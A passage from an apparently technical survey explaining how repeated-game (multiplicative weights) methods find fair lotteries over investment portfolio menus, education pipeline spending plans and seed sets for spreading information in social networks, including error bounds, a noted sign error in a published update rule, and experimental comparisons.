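A greedy routine is faster still, taking time of order np. At each step it adds the portfolio that reduces the total shortfall most. The average return from its menu is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best menu's, but this is a weak guarantee on the shortfall. If tailor-made portfolios would return 10 percent on average and the best menu returns 9.5 percent, the guarantee allows the greedy menu to return only about 6 percent, a shortfall of 4 points instead of half a point.

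Diana and colleagues also consider investors who may hold a portfolio above their risk limit, with a shortfall equal to a constant α times the excess risk. The best portfolio for a block of neighbouring investors can now lie between two investors' limits. The block's shortfall is a convex function of the portfolio's risk, so the firm can still find its minimum exactly and use the same recursion.

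### The guarantee, and a sign error in the printed rule

Theorem 4 of the paper combines the dynamic program with Freund and Schapire's bound. Let B be an upper limit on the tailor-made returns. After T rounds, which take time of order Tn²p, the largest expected group shortfall under the mixture of all T menus is at most

V + B(√(2 ln g / T) + (ln g)/T).

With 3 groups and 500 rounds, as in the paper's experiments, the error term is about 0.068B. If the highest tailor-made return is 10 percent a year, that is about 0.68 percentage points.

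This error is large compared with the shortfalls. If tailor-made returns are spread evenly between 0 and B, five evenly spaced portfolios leave an average shortfall of about 0.083B, and the guarantee after 500 rounds allows a shortfall nearly twice as large. Reducing the error term to 0.01B takes about 22,000 rounds. But because the dynamic program is exact, the firm can use the stopping test from the previous section without any correction and can often stop much earlier.

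The game can improve on the dynamic program alone by mixing menus. Suppose each of the four investors is a group of one. Every menu of two portfolios leaves someone with a shortfall of at least 1, but a mixture of four menus brings everyone's expected shortfall down to 0.6.

| Returns of the two portfolios | Probability | Investor 1 | Investor 2 | Investor 3 | Investor 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
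| 1 and 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No mixture does better, because every menu has a weighted shortfall of at least 0.6 when the adversary puts weight 0.4 on investor 4 and 0.2 on each of the others.

The rule printed in the 2020 preprint, with β raised to the power of the group's shortfall divided by B, has the wrong sign, as the previous section explained. The proof needs the inverse factor:

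new weight of group k ∝ w(k) · (1 + √(2 ln g / T))^(shortfall of group k / B).

Suppose the firm starts with the portfolios that return 1 and 4, which leave investors 2 and 4 with a shortfall of 1 each. Under the printed rule, it offers the same menu in every round, and the worst shortfall stays at 1. Under the corrected rule, the weights on investors 2 and 4 rise, and the firm switches to the portfolios that return 2 and 4. It then alternates between these two menus. Both menus leave investor 4 with a shortfall, so the weight on investor 4 keeps rising. With T = 500 and B = 5, the firm first offers the portfolios that return 2 and 5 in round 50. Theorem 4 guarantees that the worst expected shortfall is at most 0.99 by the end of the run.

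The theorem is unaffected, because its proof relies on Freund and Schapire's result, which uses the correct direction. The slip may come from a closely related algorithm in *Pipeline Interventions* (2020), a paper on public spending. The formula there is the same, but the exponent is a reward, so reducing the weight of groups with high rewards correctly shifts weight to the worst-off.

It is less clear which rule produced the experimental results. In an appendix, Diana and colleagues describe their code as multiplying weights by exp(−η · shortfall / B), which has the same wrong sign. But they report choosing step sizes for which the mixture came close to the best possible ex ante value. The printed rule would not generally achieve that, so the code may differ from its description.

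The paper appeared at the 2021 conference on Economics and Computation with a revised abstract, in which Diana and colleagues allow portfolios at "lower or approximately equal risk". Schutzman (2021) covers the same design problem in the first chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Processes And Social Values*. Neither abstract includes a correction to the update. Anyone who implements the method can check the sign after one round, when the group with the largest shortfall should have the largest weight.

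### What a single fixed menu can achieve

Most investment firms will want one fixed menu rather than a mixture of menus. A firm with a mixture could draw a new menu every year, but investors would have to keep moving their money. It could instead draw a menu separately for each investor, but then it would have to run every portfolio in the mixture. If it can afford that, it may as well offer all the portfolios to everyone.

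Theorem 2 shows how much a firm can lose by using a fixed menu instead of a randomized one of the same size. Suppose p + 1 investors have tailor-made returns 1, 2, 3 and so on, and are divided into g groups that are as equal in size as possible. With p portfolios, the firm can match every investor but one, whose shortfall is 1. With 5 portfolios and 3 groups, for example, the six investors form three pairs, and any fixed menu leaves some pair with an average shortfall of at least 1/2. If the firm instead picks the unmatched investor uniformly at random, every pair has an expected average shortfall of 1/6.

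The fixed menu is three times worse in this example, and about g times worse in general. In this construction, the factor can't exceed p + 1, however many groups there are, because randomising only spreads a shortfall of 1 over p + 1 investors.

By Theorem 3, the best fixed menu of gp portfolios is at least as good for the worst-off group as the best mixture of menus with p portfolios each. Suppose the firm finds the best p portfolios for each of the g groups and offers them all together. Extra choices never hurt an investor in this model, so each group does at least as well as it would with only its own best p portfolios. No mixture of menus of size p can give a group a lower expected shortfall than its own best p portfolios do.

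The firm can build this menu without a game by running the dynamic program once per group. With 3 groups and 5 portfolios for each group, that takes three runs and gives a menu of up to 15 portfolios. Fewer are often enough. In the example with six investors, adding a single portfolio removes every shortfall.

### Finding the best fixed menu directly

A firm that can't add portfolios has to solve the ex post problem, which is to find the single menu of p portfolios with the smallest worst-group shortfall. The recursion above can't solve it because it stores only the best total for each smaller problem, which is enough only when the firm is minimising a total. To minimise the largest group shortfall, the firm has to store every combination of group shortfalls that could still lead to the best menu, since a partial menu that is bad for group 1 may turn out best if the remaining portfolios serve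 group 1 well.

Diana and colleagues keep the number of combinations finite by rounding each group's shortfall up to a multiple of ε/p. Each portfolio adds at most one rounding error of that size, so after p portfolios the total error is at most ε. Their Theorem 5 gives a running time of order

n²p · (⌈Bp/ε⌉ + 1)^g.

The slower algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. For 5 portfolios, 3 groups and an error of 0.05B, the second factor in the running time is 101³, or about a million. With 10 groups, it is about 10²⁰, which makes the calculation impractical. For the same error, the repeated game needs 923 rounds with 3 groups and 1,934 with 10. However, the game's guarantee applies to a mixture of menus, while the slower algorithm's applies to a single menu.

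If the groups are consecutive ranges of risk limits, the firm can find a fixed menu much faster. This is often roughly true in practice when investors are grouped by wealth, because wealthier people generally tolerate more risk. The algorithm sets a target shortfall and goes through the groups from the most cautious to the boldest. For each group, it finds the smallest number of additional portfolios that brings the average shortfall down to the target. If several sets of that size work, it chooses the one whose riskiest portfolio has the highest risk, because that is the only portfolio from earlier groups that later investors would want.

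Using as few portfolios as possible for the current group is always safe. The firm can place any portfolio it saves at the lowest risk limit in the next group, where it is at least as good as any portfolio the earlier groups could have passed on to that group. If the menu needs more than p portfolios, the target is too low. A binary search finds the lowest target that works, to within ε. The running time is of order p · log(B/ε) times the sum of the squared group sizes, and it does not grow exponentially with the number of groups.

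### Experiments with fifty investors

Diana and colleagues tested the methods on returns from 50 heavily traded US stocks between 2005 and 2020. They drew 50 investors at random from three groups with average risk limits of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The groups overlapped slightly, so the algorithm for consecutive ranges did not apply. The firm could offer 5 portfolios. Diana and colleagues averaged the results over 100 draws of investors.

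Diana and colleagues compared the game with three other methods. An integer linear program was used to find the fixed menu with the lowest worst-group shortfall, while the dynamic program and the greedy routine minimised the average shortfall over all investors. The game ran for 500 rounds. For its step sizes, they tried several multiples of a theoretical value and kept the ones that converged quickly to a good mixture, so the step sizes differed from those in the theorem.

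To get a fixed menu from the game, they first pooled every portfolio that appeared in any of the 500 menus. The pooled menu had a lower worst-group shortfall and a lower average shortfall than the menus from the other three methods. But it contained between 8 and 19 portfolios, with a median of 13, while the others had 5, and any method would do better with that many. Running the dynamic program three times, once for each group, would also have given a menu of up to 15 portfolios, with the guarantee of Theorem 3.

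The pooled portfolios often came in clusters with nearly equal risk. Diana and colleagues therefore repeatedly found the two closest portfolios and removed the riskier one. Everyone who held the removed portfolio can instead hold the other, which has only a slightly lower return.

| Fixed menu from the game | Number of portfolios | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All portfolios pooled | 8 to 19 | Lower shortfalls than the other methods with 5 portfolios |
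| Thinned, no extras | 5 | Highest shortfalls of all the methods |
| Thinned, two extras | 7 | Lower average shortfall than the dynamic program with 5, and lower worst-group shortfall than the integer program with 5 |

Only the comparison at 5 portfolios gives every method a menu of the same size, and there the game does worse than the other methods, even the greedy routine. With two extra portfolios, the thinned menu does better than the others, but it is then 40 percent larger. It would have been fairer to run the integer program with 7 portfolios as well.

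The game took 0.3 seconds per draw on a laptop, about 47 times faster than the integer program, which took 14 seconds. Diana and colleagues did not tune the integer program beyond choosing a fast solver. Speed hardly matters at this size, because a computer could check all 2.1 million menus of 5 portfolios. It would matter more with 500 investors, where checking every menu is no longer practical.

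A firm that needs exactly p portfolios can also keep the menu with the lowest worst-group shortfall among those played in the game. This takes almost no extra computation, because the game already computes every group's shortfall under each menu. For the four investors above, the menu chosen this way has a worst shortfall of 1, the best any fixed menu can do. There is no guarantee that this method works as well in general, and the experiments did not include it.

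### How many investors the firm has to sample

A firm usually designs its menu before it knows all its future customers. It can draw a sample of investors, find a menu or mixture for them, and hope that the shortfalls will be similar in the whole population. Theorem 8 gives a sample size that is large enough. If the smallest group makes up a share π of the population, and

n ≥ (2/π) · [4B² ln(8g/δ)/ε² + ln(2g/δ)],

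then with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's expected shortfall in the sample is within ε of its value in the population. This holds for all mixtures of menus at once, so it covers whichever one the algorithm returns.

The formula includes π, the smallest group's share of the population, because the firm samples from the whole population and needs enough members of that group. For three equal groups, an error of 0.05B and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 59,300 investors. If the smallest group were 1 percent of the population, it would require nearly 2 million.

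The formula does not depend on the number of portfolios, even though a larger menu gives the firm more ways to overfit its sample. This is because an investor's return rises in steps as their risk limit increases, with one step at each portfolio. The step heights add up to at most B, however many steps there are. Sampling error affects only the share of investors who reach each step, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in all those shares at once.

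Diana and colleagues checked this with menus of 9 portfolios, made by thinning the game's output. They designed the menus from samples of 25 to 500 investors and measured the shortfalls on 5,000 new investors from the same distribution, repeating each test 100 times. Shortfalls among the new investors fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts, but the theoretical bound was about ten times higher than the observed errors. Shortfalls within the samples rose as the samples grew, because the same 9 portfolios had to suit more people.

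## Education and job pipelines, with a small error in the best response

An investment firm can compute its best response exactly. A government that wants to improve children's prospects has a harder problem, because the benefit of spending on one stage of education depends on the stages before and after it. In *Pipeline Interventions*, Arunachaleswaran, Kannan, Roth and Ziani study a simplified version of this problem. Their designer can compute a best response to within any chosen error, but not exactly.

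### The model

The pipeline has k layers with w positions in each. The first layer might stand for family circumstances and the later ones for preschool, school and college. The last layer stands for jobs, each with a reward. People move at random from layer to layer, with probabilities that depend only on their current position. If the matrix Mₜ holds the probabilities for the step from layer t to layer t + 1, the expected reward of someone who starts in position j is

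Rᵀ Mₖ₋₁ ⋯ M₁ eⱼ,

where R lists the rewards and eⱼ puts probability 1 on position j.

The designer can change the matrices within a budget B, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, and some probabilities may have to stay fixed. The probabilities out of each position must still sum to 1, so raising one by 0.1 means lowering others by a total of 0.1, which uses 0.2 of the budget.

The options are the spending plans that fit the budget, and the groups are the w starting positions. The designer wants to maximize the lowest expected reward across starting positions. If R_max is the highest reward, a group's loss is 1 − (expected reward)/R_max, which lies between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many plans, but the convergence bound depends only on the number of groups.

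### Why a lottery can beat every single plan

With only two layers, there is one matrix to change, and expected rewards are linear in it. The average of two plans within budget is then also within budget, and it gives everyone the average of their two rewards, so choosing between the plans by lottery has no advantage. With three or more layers, expected rewards depend on a product of matrices, so the problem is no longer convex, and the average of two plans can be worse than choosing between them by coin toss.

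An example in the paper's Appendix C has two starting positions, each with its own three-step path. Every step succeeds with probability 1/2, and only people who complete all three steps get the reward of 1, so both positions start with an expected reward of 0.125. A budget of 0.6 is enough to raise three of the probabilities by 0.1 each.

| Plan | Upper start | Lower start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the upper path only | 0.216 | 0.125 |
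| Improve the lower path only | 0.125 | 0.216 |
| Spend half on each path | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Toss a coin between the first two plans | 0.1705 | 0.1705 |

Concentrated spending works better because the improvements along a path multiply together. The full budget adds 0.091 to one path's reward, while half the budget adds only 0.041.

A single plan can do better than an even split if the designer also moves people from the lower start onto the upper path, so that both groups benefit from the same improvements. Suppose the designer raises the last two steps of the upper path by about 0.084 each and redirects 13.3 percent of the lower starters, who would otherwise have failed at the first step. Both positions then have an expected reward of 0.1703.

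Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no single plan gives both starts an expected reward of at least 0.1705. The two expected rewards can sum to at most 0.341, and a plan reaches that total only if it spends equally on all three steps and concentrates the later improvements on one path. Any such plan gives one start at least 0.18 and the other at most 0.161.

The lottery's advantage over the best single plan is therefore only about 0.0002 here. It can be much larger if people can't switch paths. With a budget of 3, the coin toss would then give each position 0.5625, compared with 0.422 under the best single plan. However, the lottery is fair only before the coin is tossed.

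### The designer's step is welfare maximisation

In each round, the designer can treat the adversary's weights as the shares of an imaginary population that starts in each position. The game does not use the real population shares. The designer's best response is the plan with the highest average reward for the imaginary population.

A dynamic program solves this problem approximately, working backwards from the last step. At each layer, it loops over a fine grid of possible distributions of people over the positions, and over every remaining budget that is a multiple of a small number s. For each combination, it tries every grid distribution for the next layer and every amount of money to leave for later steps. It has already stored good matrices for those later steps, so a linear program only needs to find the matrix for the current step. The dynamic program then keeps the best result.

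The loss from using a grid is at most 3(k − 1)s · R_max. Each of the k − 1 steps loses up to s · R_max from rounding the budget and up to 2s · R_max from rounding the distributions. Rounding errors don't grow as people move through the pipeline, because passing two distributions through the same matrix never moves them further apart.

Theorem 1 gives a running time of order

k · (B/s) · (1/s)^(w²) · f(w),

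where f(w) is the time for one linear program and is polynomial in w. The loops in the pseudocode suggest a different count. They go through pairs of distributions and pairs of budgets, which gives (1/s)^(2w) · (B/s)² linear programs per step. On either count, the running time is polynomial in the depth k when the width is fixed, but exponential in a power of the width w.

The algorithm calls the welfare solver, although the paper's introduction describes the method as a reduction to the ex post problem of finding the best single plan. The welfare solver needs less computation per round, because an ex post solver has to track a separate distribution for every starting position, which raises the exponent printed in the paper from w² to w⁴.

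Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, prove that a welfare solver is enough to find fair lotteries in many other problems. The solver only has to work when each person's utility is multiplied by an arbitrary non-negative constant, which is what the adversary's weights do here. The resulting lottery maximises the smallest expected utility, then the second smallest, and so on.

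### What an additive error does

Suppose every answer's weighted loss is within ε of the best response's. Then only one of the two lines in the convergence proof changes.

1. The largest expected group loss under the mixture is at most the average weighted loss plus Δ. This still holds, because the bound on the adversary's online regret applies to any sequence of options.
2. Each answer now has a weighted loss of at most V + ε instead of V, so the average weighted loss is at most V + ε.

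The largest expected group loss is therefore at most V + ε + Δ, which weakens the guarantee by exactly ε. The errors don't accumulate over the rounds because the solution is an average of the answers, and T errors of at most ε average to at most ε. If the solver's accuracy varies from round to round, only its average error matters.

No better bound is possible in general. If two groups always have the same loss and every plan the solver returns is ε worse than the best one, the mixture of those plans is also ε worse.

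*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) uses the symmetric form of the theorem, in which a player who always comes within ε of a best response has an average online regret of at most ε. The error there arises because an auditor sees only a sample of the learner's classifiers, but it adds the same term to the bound as an error from a grid.

Lemma 2 of *Pipeline Interventions* states the result for rewards. After T rounds, the lowest expected reward under the mixture falls short of the best achievable value by at most

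R_max · (ε + √(2 ln w / T) + (ln w)/T).

The first term comes from the solver, and the other two are the usual Δ with w groups. The pseudocode uses ε for both the grid parameter and the solver's error, but to get an error of ε, the designer needs a finer grid, with s = ε/(3(k − 1)).

### Dividing the error between rounds and grid

A designer who accepts a total error of 0.05 · R_max can choose how much of it may come from the solver. The table shows three choices for a pipeline with three positions per layer. It estimates the relative amounts of computation from the number of linear programs solved in the loops, which grows as 1/ε⁸ when w = 3.

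| Solver's error, ε | Error from rounds, Δ | Rounds | Cost of a round, relative to even split | Total cost, relative to even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1,428 | 1,526 | 605 |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 3,603 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 22,192 | 0.023 | 0.14 |

The last choice is close to the best possible. Adding rounds takes less computation than refining the grid, since the number of rounds grows only as 1/Δ². The designer should therefore divide the error roughly in the ratio of the exponents, 8 to 2, with four fifths allotted to the solver.

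Even so, the calculation is far too large to run. With five layers and ε = 0.04, s is 1/300. The paper's bound on the grid is then up to 27 million distributions per layer, or about 7 × 10¹⁴ pairs for one middle step and one pair of budgets. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report no experiments. Their algorithm shows that the problem is tractable in principle for narrow pipelines, and a faster solver with a proven additive error could replace it without changing the rest of the argument.

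### Why the exponent is the reward

The adversary updates the weights by the rule

new weight of position i ∝ old weight · β^(expected reward of i / R_max), with β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln w / T)).

The portfolio paper prints a rule of the same form, but it is wrong there because the exponent is a shortfall. Here the exponent is a reward, which the adversary tries to minimize, so the rule correctly takes the most weight away from the positions that are doing best.

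In the two-path example, suppose T = 100 and the solver starts by improving the upper path. The weight on the lower start rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, which is enough to make the solver improve the lower path in round 2. The weights are then equal again. If the solver breaks the tie the same way each time, the two plans alternate, and after 100 rounds the mixture is exactly the coin toss.

### Wide pipelines and the price of fairness

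Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that the exponential dependence on width is hard to avoid when the designer must choose a single plan. If the width is unbounded, it is NP-hard to find a plan whose lowest expected reward is within a factor of 2 of the best possible, even with 17 layers. The abstract of the 2022 journal version of *Pipeline Interventions* states the result for any constant factor.

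The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find a small set of points in a network that touches every link. Each link becomes a starting position and each point becomes a long path. People who start at a link go to the path of one of its two endpoints, each with probability 1/2. Spending is effective only when it improves a whole path, and the budget covers only a limited number of paths. If a plan gives every starting position a good reward, the points whose paths it improves therefore form a small vertex cover. This argument does not directly apply to lotteries, because a lottery can improve different paths in different draws.

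Their bounds on the "price of fairness" also concern single plans. The price is the highest average reward the budget could buy, divided by the average reward under a plan that is best for the worst-off position. Suppose there are five starting positions and a budget of 1, nearly everyone starts in the same position, everyone initially ends up with a reward of 0, and the only other reward is 1. Spending the whole budget on the large group gives an average reward of nearly 0.5. The fair plan divides the budget equally among the positions and gives an average of 0.1.

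| Budget | Highest possible price of fairness |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 2 | Between w and w + 1 |
| From 2 to 2w | 2w/B |
| 2w or more | 1 |

The upper bounds assume that the designer may change every probability. A budget of 2w removes the conflict because it is enough to send everyone in the second-to-last layer to the highest reward. The example above has only two layers, so a lottery could not lower the price of fairness there.

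### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a person's chances depend only on their current position, so two students at the same college have the same prospects, whatever schools they came from. It also assumes that colleges and employers have unlimited places and don't change their behaviour in response to the plan. The linear cost function is less of a restriction, because the algorithms also work with convex costs that rise steadily with the size of a change. A designer can therefore make later interventions more expensive.

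The designer also has to know the transition probabilities. *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't* (2026) estimates such probabilities from social mobility data and groups people into broader categories when the data set is small. Broad categories keep w low, as the dynamic program requires, but they hide the worst-off people inside a larger group. Estimation errors can easily exceed the algorithm's own error. If the estimates put 2 percent of people in the wrong position at each of four steps, the predicted rewards can be off by nearly 8 percent of R_max.

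The pipeline model also covers only one generation. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2022) models a university whose admissions affect the average wealth of the next generation. If the university values wealth as well as talent, a poor group can remain poor indefinitely while a richer one stays rich. A single large subsidy is then often more cost-effective than a series of smaller ones, unless society heavily discounts the future.

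Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, find that even a society that aims only to maximise its total payoff over several generations can favour poorer applicants over slightly better-performing richer ones, because the poorer applicants' children will benefit too. A model with one generation can therefore overstate how much fairness reduces total payoff.

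## Spreading information in networks, with a best response only within a constant factor

Fast algorithms for spreading information through a social network may fall short of the best response by a fixed proportion, so a campaign can't make the error as small as computing time allows, as the designer of a pipeline can. In their paper on influence maximisation, Becker and colleagues show that the repeated game still works, and that its final guarantee loses the same proportion as a single best response.

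### Who hears about a campaign

Suppose a campaign for HIV prevention can inform only k people directly. These people, called seeds, pass the message on. In the independent cascade model, everyone who has just heard the message gets one chance to inform each of their contacts, and each link has its own probability of success. The cascade ends when nobody new hears the message. The model is equivalent if we randomly decide beforehand which links will succeed. A person then hears the message if a chain of successful links leads to them from a seed.

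Campaigns usually try to maximise the expected number of people who hear their message, which can leave out people with few connections. Becker and colleagues simulate a network with a core of 50 people and a periphery of 150. Two people in the core know each other with probability 0.5, any other two with probability 0.1, and each link transmits with probability 0.05. A standard algorithm choosing k = 5 seeds picks most of them from the core. The average person in the core hears the message with probability above 0.25, compared with about 0.05 in the periphery.

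A fair campaign tries to raise the worst-off community's chance of receiving the information. A community's chance is the average of its members' chances, and a community can be a single person. In this section, V is the highest value that the lowest expected chance of any community can reach.

*On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi) points out that this objective still allows large gaps between communities. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a welfare measure that rewards both total spread and smaller gaps. *Gaps in Information Access in Social Networks* (Fish, Bashardoust and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to prefer the minimum, which it treats as one of a family of averages that includes the ordinary and geometric means. Under any other average in the family, the best campaign may spend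 its whole budget on a better-off group and leave a worse-off one no better off, even though the money could have helped it. Maximising the minimum rules this out, although the gap between the groups can still grow.

### Why a single seed set is hard to choose

The obvious method is to add seeds one at a time, always choosing the person who raises the lowest chance most. Suppose nine people stand in a line, each link transmits with probability 1/2, and the campaign has two seeds. The first seed goes to the person in the middle, which gives the two people at the ends a chance of 1/16. No second seed can help both ends, so the lowest chance stays at 1/16. Seeding the third and seventh people instead would raise it to 1/4. Fish and colleagues use a similar line to show that the lowest chance this method achieves, as a fraction of the best possible, can shrink exponentially as the network grows.

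They also prove that no fast algorithm can do well on every network. Their construction amounts to a network in which a director can inform the leaders of several clubs, each leader can inform the club's members, and every member belongs to two clubs. Nobody can inform the director, so the director has to be a seed, which leaves k seeds for the leaders. Every link transmits with probability q.

If some k clubs together include every member, seeding their leaders gives each member a chance of at least q. Otherwise, some member can hear only through a leader who has first heard from the director, which happens with probability at most 1 − (1 − q²)², or about 2q². With q = 0.05, the lowest chance is at least 0.05 in the first case and at most 0.005 in the second. An algorithm that always achieved more than a tenth of the best value could therefore tell whether k clubs are enough, which is the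 NP-hard vertex cover problem from the previous section. Because q can be arbitrarily small, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP.

### What a lottery changes

Suppose there are three clubs, each pair shares one member, and the campaign can seed one leader besides the director. Whichever leader it picks, one member is outside that leader's club and has a chance of only 0.005. If the campaign draws the leader at random, each member is in the seeded club two times out of three and has an expected chance of 0.037, more than seven times as high. The value of the best lottery doesn't drop sharply when k clubs just fail to include everyone, so an algorithm can approximate it without solving the vertex cover problem.

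Becker and colleagues compare lotteries that draw a whole seed set, with k people on average, with lotteries that choose each person independently, with probabilities that add up to k. Suppose two people can each inform the other with probability 1/2, and k = 1. If one of them is always the seed, the other has a 1/2 chance of being informed. Choosing the seed by a coin toss gives both an expected chance of 3/4. Choosing each person independently with probability 1/2 gives them only 0.625, because sometimes both become seeds and sometimes neither does. The best lottery over sets is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as good as the best one with independent choices.

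For both kinds, Becker and colleagues guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best value, minus a small additive error. They use a linear program of moderate size for separate decisions, where no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the factor unless P = NP. The repeated game is for lotteries over sets. Finding the best lottery is also NP-hard, but it is not known whether a better factor is possible.

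### The designer's step

In each round, the adversary's community weights determine a weight for each person, as they do for investors. The designer then looks for the set of k seeds with the highest weighted expected reach. This is ordinary influence maximisation except that some people count for more than others.

The greedy routine adds seeds one at a time, each time choosing the person who most increases the weighted reach. It failed for the lowest chance, but it works here because weighted reach has diminishing returns, meaning that a new seed adds less when there are already more seeds. At any point, adding all k members of the best set would close the gap to the best value, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is less than 1/e.

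The additive error comes from estimating each person's chance of hearing the information. Computing these chances exactly is intractable in general, so the designer simulates the coin tosses for the whole network many times and counts how often each person hears it. The paper gives a bound on how many simulations are needed for the estimates to be accurate for all 2ⁿ seed sets at once. For 200 people, a total error of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound is about 333,000 simulated networks.

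### How the factor carries through the game

Let α be the share of the best weighted reach that the oracle guarantees, here 1 − 1/e. The proof needs two steps.

1. As in the original proof, some seed set has a weighted chance of at least V under any weights. The oracle's answer therefore has a weighted chance of at least αV in every round.
2. As before, the lowest community's average chance is at least the average weighted chance minus Δ.

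Together they give

lowest expected chance ≥ αV − Δ.

The factor α appears only once in the guarantee, regardless of the number of rounds, because the proof compares each answer with V and not with the previous answer. More rounds reduce Δ but leave α unchanged, so if V is 0.2, the guarantee approaches 0.126. The designer can still get an upper bound on V from any round by dividing the answer's weighted chance by α.

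A constant-factor guarantee on rewards is weak when people could do very well, because the factor applies to the chance of hearing the message, not the chance of missing it. If V is 0.95, the guarantee is only 0.60, so the worst-off community could miss the message 40 percent of the time when 5 percent was possible.

### Young's covering routine

Becker and colleagues don't use Freund and Schapire's routine. They use one that Neal Young published in 1995 for covering programs, which are linear programs that raise the smallest of several non-negative quantities as high as possible. Every community starts with weight 1, and the designer picks a small number η, such as 0.1. Each round has four steps:

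1. Turn the communities' weights into weights on people.
2. Run the greedy routine with these weights to get a set of k seeds, and compute every community's chance of hearing under it.
3. Multiply each community's weight by 1 − η times its chance.
4. Stop if the lowest community's average chance so far is at least 1 − η times the lowest weighted average chance that any seed set has had.

The solution picks one of the seed sets, each with equal probability. (The printed pseudocode divides by one more than the number of rounds, so its probabilities add up to slightly less than 1.) Every seed set has a weighted average chance of at least αV, so when the stopping rule ends the routine, the lowest expected chance is at least (1 − η)αV, apart from simulation error.

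The number of rounds is of order (ln g)/(η²V), where g is the number of communities. Seeding k of the n people at random gives everyone at least a k/n chance of getting the information, so V is at least k/n and the number of rounds is at most of order n(ln g)/(kη²). Each round adds at most one set, so the number of sets the lottery can draw grows only linearly with the number of people.

### Why small chances need a relative error

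An additive guarantee can be worthless when V is small. Suppose 1,000 people have no links at all and the campaign has 10 seeds. The best lottery gives everyone a 0.01 chance of receiving the information. If the guarantee allows an error of 0.05, always choosing the same 10 people satisfies it, even though the other 990 have no chance. A relative guarantee requires everyone to have some chance, so the lottery must include at least 100 sets of 10.

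Young's error is relative because it is a share of αV. The earlier proof of Freund and Schapire's bound can also give a relative error, with their update rule and a fixed η. In that proof, U(k) is the adversary's total loss from group k, which is now the sum of community k's chances over the rounds. The proof replaced U(k) with T, its largest possible value. When chances are low, U(k) is far below T, and keeping it gives

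U(k)/T ≥ [αV − (1 + 1/η)(ln g)/T] / (1 + η/2).

With η = 0.1 and T = 200(ln g)/(αV), the right side is 0.9αV. The number of rounds grows as 1/V, whereas getting an additive error of 0.1αV takes a number of rounds that grows as 1/V². The table compares the two numbers of rounds for ten communities when the designer wants the lowest chance to be at least 0.9αV.

| αV | Rounds with the additive bound | Rounds with the relative bound |
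| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,934 | 922 |
| 0.05 | About 185,000 | About 9,200 |
| 0.005 | About 18.4 million | About 92,000 |

The paper's main theorem does not benefit from this. It guarantees (1 − 1/e)V − ε, and its proof sets η = ε/2, so it needs on the order of n(ln g)/(kε²) rounds. Freund and Schapire's routine reaches the same additive error in about 2(ln g)/ε² rounds, without the factor n/k. Young's routine is the better choice for a designer who wants a relative error and runs enough simulations to estimate small probabilities accurately.

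*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) studies relative errors for costs instead of rewards. In its basic game, someone hides an object in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens the boxes in some order, paying a cost for each, until they find it. There are n! orders, but the best response is just to open the boxes in decreasing order of probability divided by cost. If some boxes have to come before others, finding the best response becomes NP-hard, but fast algorithms find an order that costs at most twice the minimum. Solving the game with such an algorithm gives the searcher a lottery over orders with an expected cost of at most 2(1 + ε) times the optimum.

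Their routine divides each round's payoffs by the largest one before updating the weights, and gives each round's answer a probability inversely proportional to that largest payoff. It finds the searcher's lottery in on the order of n(ln n)/ε² rounds, however large the costs are. Freund and Schapire's routine needs (μ/V)² times as many rounds for a relative error as for an additive one, where μ is the largest payoff. It can therefore be the faster of the two when the payoffs are similar in size, and much slower when a few are very large.

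The factor n is sometimes unavoidable. Hellerstein and colleagues give the example of an n × n game that costs the minimising player n on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. For n = 1,000, the optimal cost is just under 2. Mixing 20 columns equally costs about 51, which is 25 times the optimum, even though it is within 0.05 of the optimum once costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Getting within 10 percent of the optimum takes at least 834 columns.

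In experiments on 20 games with ten boxes, their routine needed about 300 rounds on average before both players' strategies were certain to be within 10 percent of each other. Freund and Schapire's routine needed about 900 with a simple lower bound on V and about 390 with a better one. Much of the difference therefore came from not knowing V.

### Experiments on social networks

Becker and colleagues tested the game on artificial networks of 40 to 500 people and real ones of about 1,000 to 10,000, including email, co-authorship and Facebook networks. They set η to 0.1 and used a fast version of the greedy routine as the oracle. The comparison methods included the greedy routine without fairness weights, the simple heuristics of Fish and colleagues, and choosing seeds uniformly at random. On the artificial networks, they also included a method by Tsang and colleagues, which has a guarantee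 of 1 − 1/e for a single seed set when there aren't too many communities.

The game had the highest ex ante values throughout. Some of this advantage comes from the measure, because most of the other methods choose one fixed set and can't benefit from averaging over draws. Uniform random seeding is a fairer comparison. On two co-authorship networks, with communities of about ten people, the game's lowest expected chance was more than twice that of random seeding.

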